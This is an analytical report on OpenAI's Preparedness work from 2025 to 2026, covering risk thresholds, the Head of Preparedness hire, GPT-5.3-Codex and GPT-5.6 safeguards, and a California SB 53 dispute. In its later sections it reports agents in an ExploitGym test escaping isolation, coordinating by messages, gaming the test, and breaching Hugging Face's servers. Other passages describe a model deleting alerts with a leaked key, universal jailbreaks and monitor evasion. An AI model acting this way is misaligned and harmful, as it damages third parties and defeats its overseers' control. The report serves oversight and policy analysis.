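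The first High designation came on July 17 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for the user, as Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explained that earlier OpenAI models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could push a model over it even if none looked important alone.

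Tests of ChatGPT agent's biological capabilities gave mixed results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very difficult questions that required searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that rarely refused requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students who had laboratory experience, but it also made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

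Tests by the AI Security Institute also suggested that models could help people without scientific training. Non-experts who used frontier models to plan how to recover a virus in the laboratory had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan of those who used only the internet. This figure compares odds rather than probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. Writing a feasible plan also falls far short of carrying it out.

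OpenAI treated GPT-5 and the Codex models that followed as High in biology too. It applied a different standard of proof in cybersecurity, where it kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High because the model had not performed consistently enough. The difference is partly justified, since a biological attack could be harder to contain and the cybersecurity tests had found specific weaknesses. But because the standards differed, the higher rating in biology does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models were more dangerous there than in computer security at the end of 2025.

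### How quickly later models passed these results

The first High designation in cybersecurity followed early in 2026. In February, the AI Security Institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time for security tasks from eight months to 4.7, and two later models exceeded both trends, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. One was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated corporate attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon succeeded in 2 of 10. By August 7, OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model, according to its announcement *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*.

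## The job listing, Altman's post and the appointment, December 2025 to February 2026

OpenAI listed the Head of Preparedness job on December 18, 2025, the day it released GPT-5.2-Codex, and Altman posted about it nine days later. Press accounts tended to merge the two, although they describe somewhat different jobs. The listing was for someone to run a testing programme for severe harm in areas such as hacking and biology. Altman began his post with users' mental health, which the listing doesn't mention.

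### The listing

OpenAI asked for someone to "own" its preparedness strategy "end-to-end", but under its Preparedness Framework, someone else makes the final decision on nearly every part of that work.

| Duty in the listing | Who has the last word under OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|
| Establish threat models | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews and approves them |
| Lead the development of capability evaluations and guide how staff interpret the results | The SAG judges whether a model has crossed a threshold |
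| Oversee the design of safeguards | The SAG judges whether they are sufficient, and the chief executive may disagree |
| Ensure that results "directly inform launch decisions" | The chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board's safety committee can halt a release |
| Refine the framework as new risks emerge | The SAG reviews proposed changes, and the chief executive decides |

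Some reporters credited the head with powers that OpenAI's listing did not include. Shibu (2025), in *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000*, wrote that the head would have to delay, restrict or redesign products that could cause serious harm. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) described the head as setting risk thresholds and deciding when a release needs restrictions.

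The head could still have considerable influence in practice. Suppose a model scores just below the warning level on a hacking test that ran for only two days. If the head presents this as a pass, the SAG may not investigate further, but if the head calls it inconclusive, the group will probably order more tests, which may delay the launch by weeks. Candela had also chaired the SAG while he led Preparedness. OpenAI did not mention the group in the listing, so applicants could not tell whether the new head would have a seat on it.

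The head would lead a "small, high-impact team" doing the core research and would work with the rest of Safety Systems and other departments to put the framework into practice. The head would therefore be responsible for the whole process but directly manage only a small part of the staff involved. OpenAI also wanted tests that could keep up with "rapid product cycles". It had released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and a successor a month later, so a four-month laboratory study of the first model would have ended long after customers had moved on to the second.

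OpenAI wanted applicants with deep technical knowledge of machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field, and experience of rigorous testing and of leading technical teams or projects across departments. It did not require a degree or a minimum number of years in work. Applicants should be comfortable making "high-stakes technical judgments under uncertainty" and able to get colleagues with different interests to agree on safety decisions. Experience with threat modelling, cybersecurity, biosecurity or deceptive models was welcome but optional. OpenAI did not ask for knowledge of psychology or medicine.

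OpenAI listed a single salary figure, $555,000, although several outlets rounded it down or wrote "up to". It also offered equity but did not say how much, so total pay could have been far higher. The full-time job was in San Francisco, in the Safety Systems department. That placed the head close to the people who build safeguards but presumably two levels below Altman, with Heidecke in between.

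### Altman's post

Altman called the job a "critical role at an important time" and gave two reasons for it. The first was mental health, where he wrote that the "potential impact" of models was something "we saw a preview of in 2025", as The Independent quoted him. His careful wording places most of the harm in the future and does not concede that ChatGPT had already hurt anyone. One would expect this caution from a chief executive whose company was defending at least nine lawsuits on the subject.

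His other reason was that models had become good enough at computer security to find critical vulnerabilities. Altman wanted applicants to work out how to give defenders the best tools while denying them to attackers, "ideally by making all systems more secure". If maintainers use the models to find and repair flaws first, it matters less who else has access. This would avoid the difficulty of telling a hired tester from a thief, but it works only where owners install the repairs, so it would not help a hospital running software that its supplier no longer maintains.

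Altman wanted to approach biology "similarly", and wrote of "how we release biological capabilities", implying that OpenAI would release them in some form. But a software maintainer can send a repair to millions of machines within days, while a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer to develop and distribute. OpenAI notes in the framework that society has few safeguards against the worst biological threats. Restricting who can use the capability therefore matters more in biology than in computer security.

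The post also asked for help to "gain confidence in the safety of running systems that can self-improve". Altman wrote of running such systems, rather than releasing them, because the danger could begin inside the company. The framework gave the new head little guidance on this risk. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards it would need at the Critical level, so Altman was in effect inviting applicants to help write them.

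Altman wrote that OpenAI had a strong foundation for measuring capabilities but now needed "more nuanced understanding and measurement" of how people could abuse them. A hacking test can show that a model writes working exploits, but it does not measure how many criminals would try to obtain them or how often they would get past the safeguards. Altman also wanted to limit the harm "both in our products and in the world". Limiting it outside OpenAI's products is harder, because the company cannot repair other companies' software or run a country's hospitals.

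He warned that these questions were hard and had little precedent, and that many ideas that sound good have "edge cases", according to California Insider's *OpenAI Looking to Hire ‘Head of Preparedness’ to Tackle AI Dangers*. OpenAI's alerts to parents may be an example. An alert that a teenager seems suicidal could save a life, but it could also endanger the child if the parent who receives it is the cause of the distress.

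Altman ended by telling applicants that the job would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". In the listing, OpenAI similarly asked for someone who could ship "high-quality work on tight timelines".

### How the listing and the post differ

In the sentence inviting people to apply, Altman names cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement, the framework's three Tracked Categories, but not mental health. His remark about abuse does not cover mental health well either, since most of the reported crises involved people using ChatGPT in ordinary ways.

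| Subject | Listing | Altman's post | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' mental health | Absent | The first challenge, but not among the tasks for applicants | No category |
| Cybersecurity | An example of a major risk area | A challenge and a task | Tracked Category |
| Biology | An example of a major risk area | A task | Tracked Category, together with chemistry |
| AI self-improvement | Absent | A task | Tracked Category |
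| Misalignment and deception | Optional experience | Absent | Covered by safeguards and Research Categories |

Altman never assigned users' mental health to the new head, and OpenAI had been handling the subject elsewhere in Safety Systems. Rogelberg nevertheless reported that the head would reduce harm to users' mental health, as did Terrence O'Brien in *Sam Altman is hiring someone to worry about the dangers of AI*, an article for the technology site The Verge. Their reading is natural, because Altman's post gives mental health as the first reason for hiring.

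Under the listing, a new head could have proposed mental health as a fourth Tracked Category. OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biology only as examples, and one of the head's duties was to develop the framework as "new risks, capabilities, or external expectations emerge".

### Mental health and the five criteria

Such a proposal would have to meet all five of the framework's criteria. On the evidence available at the end of 2025, harm to users' mental health met only some of them.

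Mental health meets the **plausible** criterion. The events of 2025 suggest a path from frontier AI to severe harm. A developer trains a model partly on users' approval, and the model becomes too agreeable. Over several weeks it confirms a vulnerable person's false belief, and the person stops sleeping, withdraws from family, and is hospitalized or dies. No court had yet decided whether ChatGPT was to blame in such a case, but the criterion requires only a believable path.

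By October OpenAI had new tests for emotional reliance and mental health, in which a language model checks whether each answer breaks OpenAI's policies. These tests measure what a model tends to do, but the "measurable" criterion requires tests of what it is able to do. Almost any fluent model is able to reinforce a delusion, so a capability test would give the same result for a careful chatbot and a dangerous one.

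OpenAI's framework does cover some tendencies. It defines two of the Research Categories, Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards, as an "ability and propensity". OpenAI could rewrite the criterion for Tracked Categories to include tendencies too, but mental health probably doesn't meet the current criterion.

OpenAI counts thousands of deaths or grave injuries as **severe** harm, even if they don't come from a single event. It had estimated that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had made the illness of 1% of them gravely worse, that would be 5,600 people, enough to meet the threshold. At 0.01%, it would be 56. The framework requires only a plausible threat model, so the higher figure might be sufficient, but it depends on an assumed share that nobody had measured.

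It is unclear whether delusions and suicides linked to chatbots meet OpenAI's **"net new"** criterion. Delusions and suicide are far older than AI, and in 2021 people could already find websites that made either more likely. But OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and no human confidant could have answered hundreds of messages a day from each of a million people. It is not known whether chatbots caused additional illness or mostly became another place where ill people talked about it.

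The **instantaneous or irremediable** criterion requires that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to remedy it. A suicide is both immediate and irremediable for one family, but mental health harm across all users accumulates over months, and OpenAI can interrupt it by changing the model, as it did in April when it restored an earlier version within about a day. An engineered virus might also kill people over many months, but no company could withdraw it. The criterion refers to "severe harms", which OpenAI defines by the thousands, so it seems to apply to the whole population, and on that reading mental health harm doesn't meet it.

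OpenAI therefore had a defensible reason for leaving mental health out of the Tracked Categories. Whether the Preparedness team should have taken on the work anyway is a separate question.

The argument for putting mental health under Preparedness is mostly that it would add discipline. In October OpenAI described its mental-health work as five steps: define the problem, begin to measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, reduce the risk, and keep measuring. Preparedness works in a similar way, but also sets thresholds in advance and requires a formal review by the SAG. Had OpenAI set a limit for sycophancy before the April update, the staff who thought the model felt off could have pointed to a failed test instead of just an impression, which the company overruled. Kolter already counted mental health among the concerns of the board's safety committee.

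The scale of ChatGPT's use is another reason. The product has 800 million weekly users, so a fault that seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them would harm 8,000 people. In a job advertisement, OpenAI says the team works on threats that "could scale to an extreme level of severity".

The framework's remedies, however, are poorly suited to mental health harms. A model that reaches High needs stronger protection against theft, which does not help a lonely person using the official app. A model that reaches Critical requires a halt to development, but a flattering model cannot harm OpenAI's users before it is released. Mental health work also takes different expertise. OpenAI had relied on more than 170 clinicians for its October update, while the Preparedness listing called for people who understand machine learning and security. A small team that took on mental health might have less time for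 rare catastrophes, and OpenAI had set a high threshold for severe harm to prevent that.

These objections are convincing reasons not to add a fourth Tracked Category, but they do not weaken the argument for thresholds. OpenAI could have left the work with the clinicians and researchers already doing it, set limits that would block a release, and had the SAG review the results.

### How observers received the vacancy

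Some observers doubted that OpenAI would find anyone suitable. In Business Insider's *Why OpenAI's $555,000 head of preparedness role may be hard to fill* (2025), Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, called the role "close to an impossible job" because the head would sometimes need to tell Altman to slow down or drop a goal. The article cited OpenAI's many releases that year, including the Sora 2 video app and a shopping feature in ChatGPT. Gizmodo made a similar point more sarcastically, imagining the head trying to make future products safe while Altman pushed for annual revenue on the scale of Walt Disney's.

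Richard Lachman, a professor of digital media at Toronto Metropolitan University, thought an experienced technology executive would do better than an academic like Mądry, because academics tend to be more cautious. He expected OpenAI to choose someone who would protect its reputation for safety while letting it grow quickly, "not quite a 'yes person,' but somebody who's going to be on brand".

Grossman identified a real difficulty, though it lies more in the rules than in finding a brave candidate. The Head of Preparedness can tell Altman to stop but has no power to make him. The head can also put the objection in writing, where the board's committee may see it.

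Others suspected that the announcement was partly for show. Quartz, a business news site, accepted that naming one responsible person answers the complaint that AI companies treat danger as a matter of opinion. It also said that with the hire, OpenAI was at minimum "trying to look like" a company that takes the hard questions seriously. The Verge more bluntly captioned the picture above O'Brien's article "ISO corporate scapegoat" (ISO means "in search of").

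The vacancy was real, and OpenAI had listed it more than a week before Altman wrote about it, though the company also had a reputation to protect. Quartz cited a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high.

The Independent noted that critics have sometimes accused OpenAI of exaggerating how powerful and dangerous its technology is in order to promote it and attract investment. That motive could explain Altman's remark about vulnerabilities, since a model that finds critical flaws is an impressive product, but the React discoveries earlier that month had shown that the remark was true. Promotion is a much weaker explanation for the warning about mental health, because few customers or investors would be drawn to a chatbot that may harm its users.

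Several outlets welcomed the news. Shibu wrote that the job reflected how seriously OpenAI took the potential for harm. CIOL (2025), a technology news site, described a shift in the discussion of AI safety from "abstract ethics to operational reality". Both relied mainly on OpenAI's description of the job. Creating a senior post is weak evidence of a change, because OpenAI had created the same one in 2023 and then left it empty for most of a year.

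### Dylan Scandinaro's appointment

Altman announced on February 3, 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro would be Head of Preparedness. VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness* reproduces his post. The announcement came 38 days after Altman publicised the vacancy, so OpenAI filled the job faster than the sceptics had predicted. The post had been vacant for ten months, and OpenAI had not advertised it for most of that time.

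Scandinaro came from Anthropic, where he had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, Tang reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI names Dylan Scandinaro, who worked on AGI safety at Anthropic*. The announcements and coverage focused on that job and included little else about his career. He was neither a prominent academic like Mądry nor the kind of seasoned executive Lachman had recommended.

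His previous employer, Anthropic, attracted more comment than he did. Dario Amodei and other researchers founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2020, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety, as Rogelberg recounted. OpenAI may have hired him partly for his training in a rival's methods, but the appointment does not show that the company had adopted Anthropic's priorities.

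Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" he had met for the role, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Altman wrote that OpenAI would soon be working with "extremely powerful models" and would need "commensurate safeguards". He said Scandinaro had a hard job ahead but that "I will sleep better tonight", according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems*. He also said he looked forward to working closely with Scandinaro on changes across the company. This suggests a wider role than the listing described, and direct access to the chief executive would help a lot in a job with so little formal power, but Altman announced no new authority for the role.

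In a short statement published in The Verge's *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic*, Scandinaro thanked Anthropic and wrote that AI was advancing rapidly, with great potential benefits and "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm". He concluded that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it!" The harm he described is much closer to the framework's definition of its subject than to the mental-health problems with which Altman had opened his December post, though Scandinaro named no particular danger.

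He joined a company that was losing senior researchers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, the model policy researcher Andrea Vallone and the economist Tom Cunningham had all left in recent months. Citing the Financial Times, it linked several departures to disagreements over research priorities, as OpenAI moved resources from exploratory projects to ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment. Neither account concerned Preparedness, but a head who depended on other departments for most of the work would have to compete with ChatGPT for their time. Six months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness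 team*).

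## Preparedness under its new head, January to July 2026

On January 23, 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would soon reach the High level in cybersecurity. He named Scandinaro Head of Preparedness on February 3. On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High in that category. OpenAI described the safeguards as the result of months of work across the company, so most of that work came before Scandinaro arrived.

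### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model to "hit" High, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more careful, stating that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out, because this was the first model to pass the warning levels on all three of the company's main hacking tests.

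OpenAI had used the same three types of test in November. On the capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had kept below High in December. On CVE-Bench, which tests models on real flaws in web applications, it scored 90% and the older model 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. That margin is thin, given that CVE-Bench is supposed to measure consistency and OpenAI said it kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model lacked it.

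The simulated networks provide better evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario, the model had to detect that an internal server was running an altered program, find a copy, work out its flaw and use it to break in. Earlier models had managed this only when testers told them exactly which part of the computer's memory to target.

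In another scenario, the network locked out an attacker who set off too many alarms. GPT-5.3-Codex set them off, found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the task. After OpenAI removed the key, the model kept trying similar tricks without success. OpenAI reasonably took the model's use of the key as a sign of skill, since a real attacker would do the same, but it was also an early case of a model reaching its goal through a mistake in the test.

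Outside testers reported mixed results. Irregular, the security firm that had tested the previous models, found GPT-5.3-Codex better than GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks (86% against 68%) but slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72% against 75%). The new model again solved none of the multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called High "a conservative deployment posture", which seems fair. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was more impressed. Its experts used the model to find new bugs in real software and saw it still making progress after tens of hours of analysis.

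### The safeguards and who could use the model

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with ordinary security work, to leave out the riskiest details of advanced work such as large-scale scanning, and to refuse harmful actions such as stealing passwords. A fast classifier monitored conversations for anything related to computer security, and a slower model assessed how risky it was. OpenAI could then send a request to a less capable model, refer the case to a human reviewer, or restrict the user's account.

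Anyone who logged in had access to the model's advanced security skills by default. To keep that access, people who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity through a new scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. They could still lose access if they repeatedly sought help with harmful actions. At launch the model was available only inside OpenAI's Codex product, according to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a post on LessWrong. Other companies could not yet build it into their own services, where thousands of people may send requests through one account and OpenAI cannot tell them apart.

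OpenAI tested the slower monitor on deliberately difficult examples. The monitor caught 88.8% of the risky answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were risky. OpenAI preferred flagging safe answers to missing attacks, though it conceded that reviewers might be slow to find a real attacker among so many false alarms.

Hired attackers also found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards for many different requests. In 1,375 hours, they found six that worked on every sample request and 14 that worked on most. The AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. It succeeded on 77.8% of the test requests OpenAI supplied, with up to 200 tries allowed for each.

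The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) nevertheless found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI argued that jailbreaks were hard to discover and that anyone who used one would still face account monitoring. That argument is convincing for a lone criminal, who would leave a long trail of flagged requests before getting an answer. But a well-funded group could spread its attempts over many accounts, and OpenAI listed banned users who return under new identities among the remaining risks.

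All of these measures targeted outsiders. OpenAI had been monitoring its own staff's use of the model for five months, but it reviewed activity only afterward. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

### California's SB 53 and the Midas Project's complaint

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Before then, a company that broke its own safety framework faced mainly embarrassment. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must cover the company's internal use of its models, including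 the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The law lets a company choose its own thresholds and safeguards rather than prescribing how safe a model must be. The company may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance, and must report certain serious incidents to the state. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. The law protects employees who assess these risks if they report a violation.

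Five days after the GPT-5.3-Codex release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the first public accusation against OpenAI under that law. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework by releasing the model without the required safeguards. The framework requires safeguards against both criminals and a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability.

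OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It said the framework requires these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which in its view GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI had included this interpretation in the system card, where it also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High model needed the safeguards. Calvin of Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

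The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The framework requires the safeguards for models with High capability in cybersecurity and treats Long-range Autonomy as a separate Research Category with no threshold. OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to carry out sabotage. But a company that wants to add a condition to a published rule can amend the rule before releasing the model. SB 53 would have made this easy, which is why Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing".

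The evidence about autonomy was also weaker than OpenAI's reply implied. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its experts, including the SAG. The same system card reported CAISI's finding that the model kept making progress for tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, against 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo found little sign that the model would deceive its developers unprompted, but warned that its skill might weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's defence was such an argument. In OpenAI's favour, the model had failed Irregular's multi-stage scenarios completely, and working for a long time on one technical problem is easier than running a secret operation.

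SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A court might therefore have to decide what the framework requires, regardless of what OpenAI sincerely believed it required. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When she wrote about the dispute again in July, she reported no ruling or penalty.

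### Further High designations, to GPT-5.6 Sol

In March, OpenAI extended the new safeguards to its general-purpose models with GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to the model's system card. Ordinary ChatGPT users now had a model that the company treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

GPT-5.6 followed as three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI began with a limited preview in June, at the US government's request, and published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on July 9. OpenAI treated all three models as High in cybersecurity and biology, and none as High in AI self-improvement.

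OpenAI judged that Sol was below Critical in cybersecurity mainly because of tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers. When it announced the preview, OpenAI said that Sol had found bugs and some components of an attack but had not assembled a complete working exploit by itself. The company cautioned that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

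For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal signals as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Other software looked for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations, which could reveal an attacker who had split a crime into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It estimated that Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

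That figure also reflects a burden on legitimate users. OpenAI expected to block some harmless requests, so it let people retry them on a less capable model. It reserved the most sensitive skills for vetted defenders. OpenAI described this as more conservative than its approach to earlier models.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user had asked for, though it rarely did so. Many of the new safeguards were switched off inside the company's own research systems, so they would not have helped much if a model did this there.

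### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit software flaws. It gave separate tasks to many copies of several models, each acting as an agent, in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. Some agents got out, found ways to exchange messages, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which they guessed might store answers to the test.

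An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26. The agents repeated one of the break-in methods and copied some private test data into a public collection.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained passwords and some internal data. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions in the attack, according to a letter to OpenAI from several states' attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). During the same period, agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and could read 956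 stored secrets. OpenAI said none of its customers' data was affected.

No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents involved had already found the expected answer by cheating, but had read online that the scoring program would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

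OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. In one earlier run, agents had sometimes earned rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which made them more likely to try it again. The agents also influenced one another. One wrote in its reasoning that the planned intrusion was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Others wrote that the activity was unethical and took no part.

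### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another | An internal OpenAI team saw examples of both |
| June 27 | Used the messages to help them move through OpenAI's network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff decided not to stop the test |
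| July 4 to 8 | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI's security team repaired the service, and hacking tests resumed |
| July 10 to 13 | Found Hugging Face passwords and broke into its systems | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Continued attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced that it had found and contained an intrusion |
| July 19 to 21 | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI responded to an alert, traced the attack to its own models, and disclosed this |

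OpenAI admitted that the managers who handled the failure in early July did not know about the agents' messages, although colleagues had seen them in May and June. Those colleagues did not pass the information to the people who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI accepted that some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on July 21, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The July 19 alert was internal, but Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI contacted it. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI had failed to notice a hack lasting several days, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI's later timeline supports their account, with eight days between the first break-in on July 11 and the alert.

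OpenAI's most serious admission was that the tests that led to the intrusion ran without its software for monitoring the models' written reasoning. It used this software in many of its large training runs and for most of its staff's use of programming agents. When OpenAI ran the software on the records afterwards, it found that the security team would have been alerted more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, and OpenAI used the version of the software it had in August, but it suggests that an existing tool could have prevented most of the harm.

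OpenAI had deliberately left other protections off, as it usually does in a capability evaluation. It later found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the test's infrastructure. Using them in a hacking test would have hidden some of the ability the testers wanted to measure. The reasoning monitor would not have had this drawback, because it can watch a model without changing how the model behaves.

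The incident also complicated OpenAI's case for strict safeguards on its public models. Hugging Face's security team did not yet know whose model was responsible when it described the attack in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had first tried to analyse the evidence with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used a freely downloadable model. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access scheme, but a defender who applies for such access only after an attack has begun may get it too late.

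### Whether the models had reached Critical

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that several experts thought the company's models had already reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin thought the internal model appeared to meet the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if the model did not meet it, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

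The July attack does not clearly meet the first of the framework's two definitions of Critical, which requires working exploits for zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counted at least three previously unknown flaws, but these were in the systems of only two companies, too few to count as "many." Johnston thought the models had reached Critical, but said the phrase about severity levels might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

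The case is much stronger under the second definition, which covers devising new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. The agents' goal was to solve a test, and they chose the target, found the flaws and carried out the attack over several days without human direction. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed advanced models could find and exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems" without seeing the source code.

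Some doubt remains because passwords that other people had exposed on the internet helped the agents get started, and it is debatable whether Hugging Face's systems were hardened in the framework's sense. Many agents also shared their discoveries, so the attack shows what a group could do with a great deal of computing power, not one copy alone. That matters less than it seems, because the framework is about the harm a model makes possible, and anyone who controls a model can run many copies.

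The internal model probably met the second definition, or came close enough to warrant caution. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out. By the same reasoning, it should have treated the internal model as Critical unless it had evidence that the model fell short.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It said it was conducting a thorough review, and that the SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would consider the results under the framework. It also deactivated and encrypted the internal model and withdrew researchers' access, so in practice it stopped work on that model without calling it Critical. In August, OpenAI discussed the incident separately from the evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the threshold.

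The case is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not lead the attack. But on July 9, two days before agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in the system card that Sol and Terra had been unable to complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets in its tests. The model that led the agents was comparable to Sol in scale. Epoch AI argued that expert assessments and existing tests had already given reason to expect this level of ability. If so, better monitoring would have helped more than better capability tests.

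The attack also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had argued then that it needed safeguards against a misaligned model only if the model could work independently for long periods. Johnston pointed out that the July models had done so and asked, "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI might answer that the rule covers large-scale internal use, not tests. That would be a poor defence of the rule, because an agent in a test can reach the same network as one helping an engineer.

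SB 53 provided no remedy either, because the incident fell outside its disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law's definition of a reportable incident helps explain why. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, while other harm generally counts only if it results from a risk on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. Other states relied on their general powers, and in late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

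### What is known of Scandinaro's part

Scandinaro led Preparedness for about five months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). By August he had moved to studying the implications of recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that improves AI), and OpenAI had divided responsibility for Preparedness among several research leaders.

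Little else about his work is public. He started too late to have shaped much of the GPT-5.3-Codex release, and OpenAI credited the decision on its safeguards to the SAG. He headed Preparedness when the company released GPT-5.6 and when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI has not said what he recommended in either case. Its August account of the incident does not name the team that saw the first signs in May, the staff who let the test continue in June, or the managers who led the response in July.

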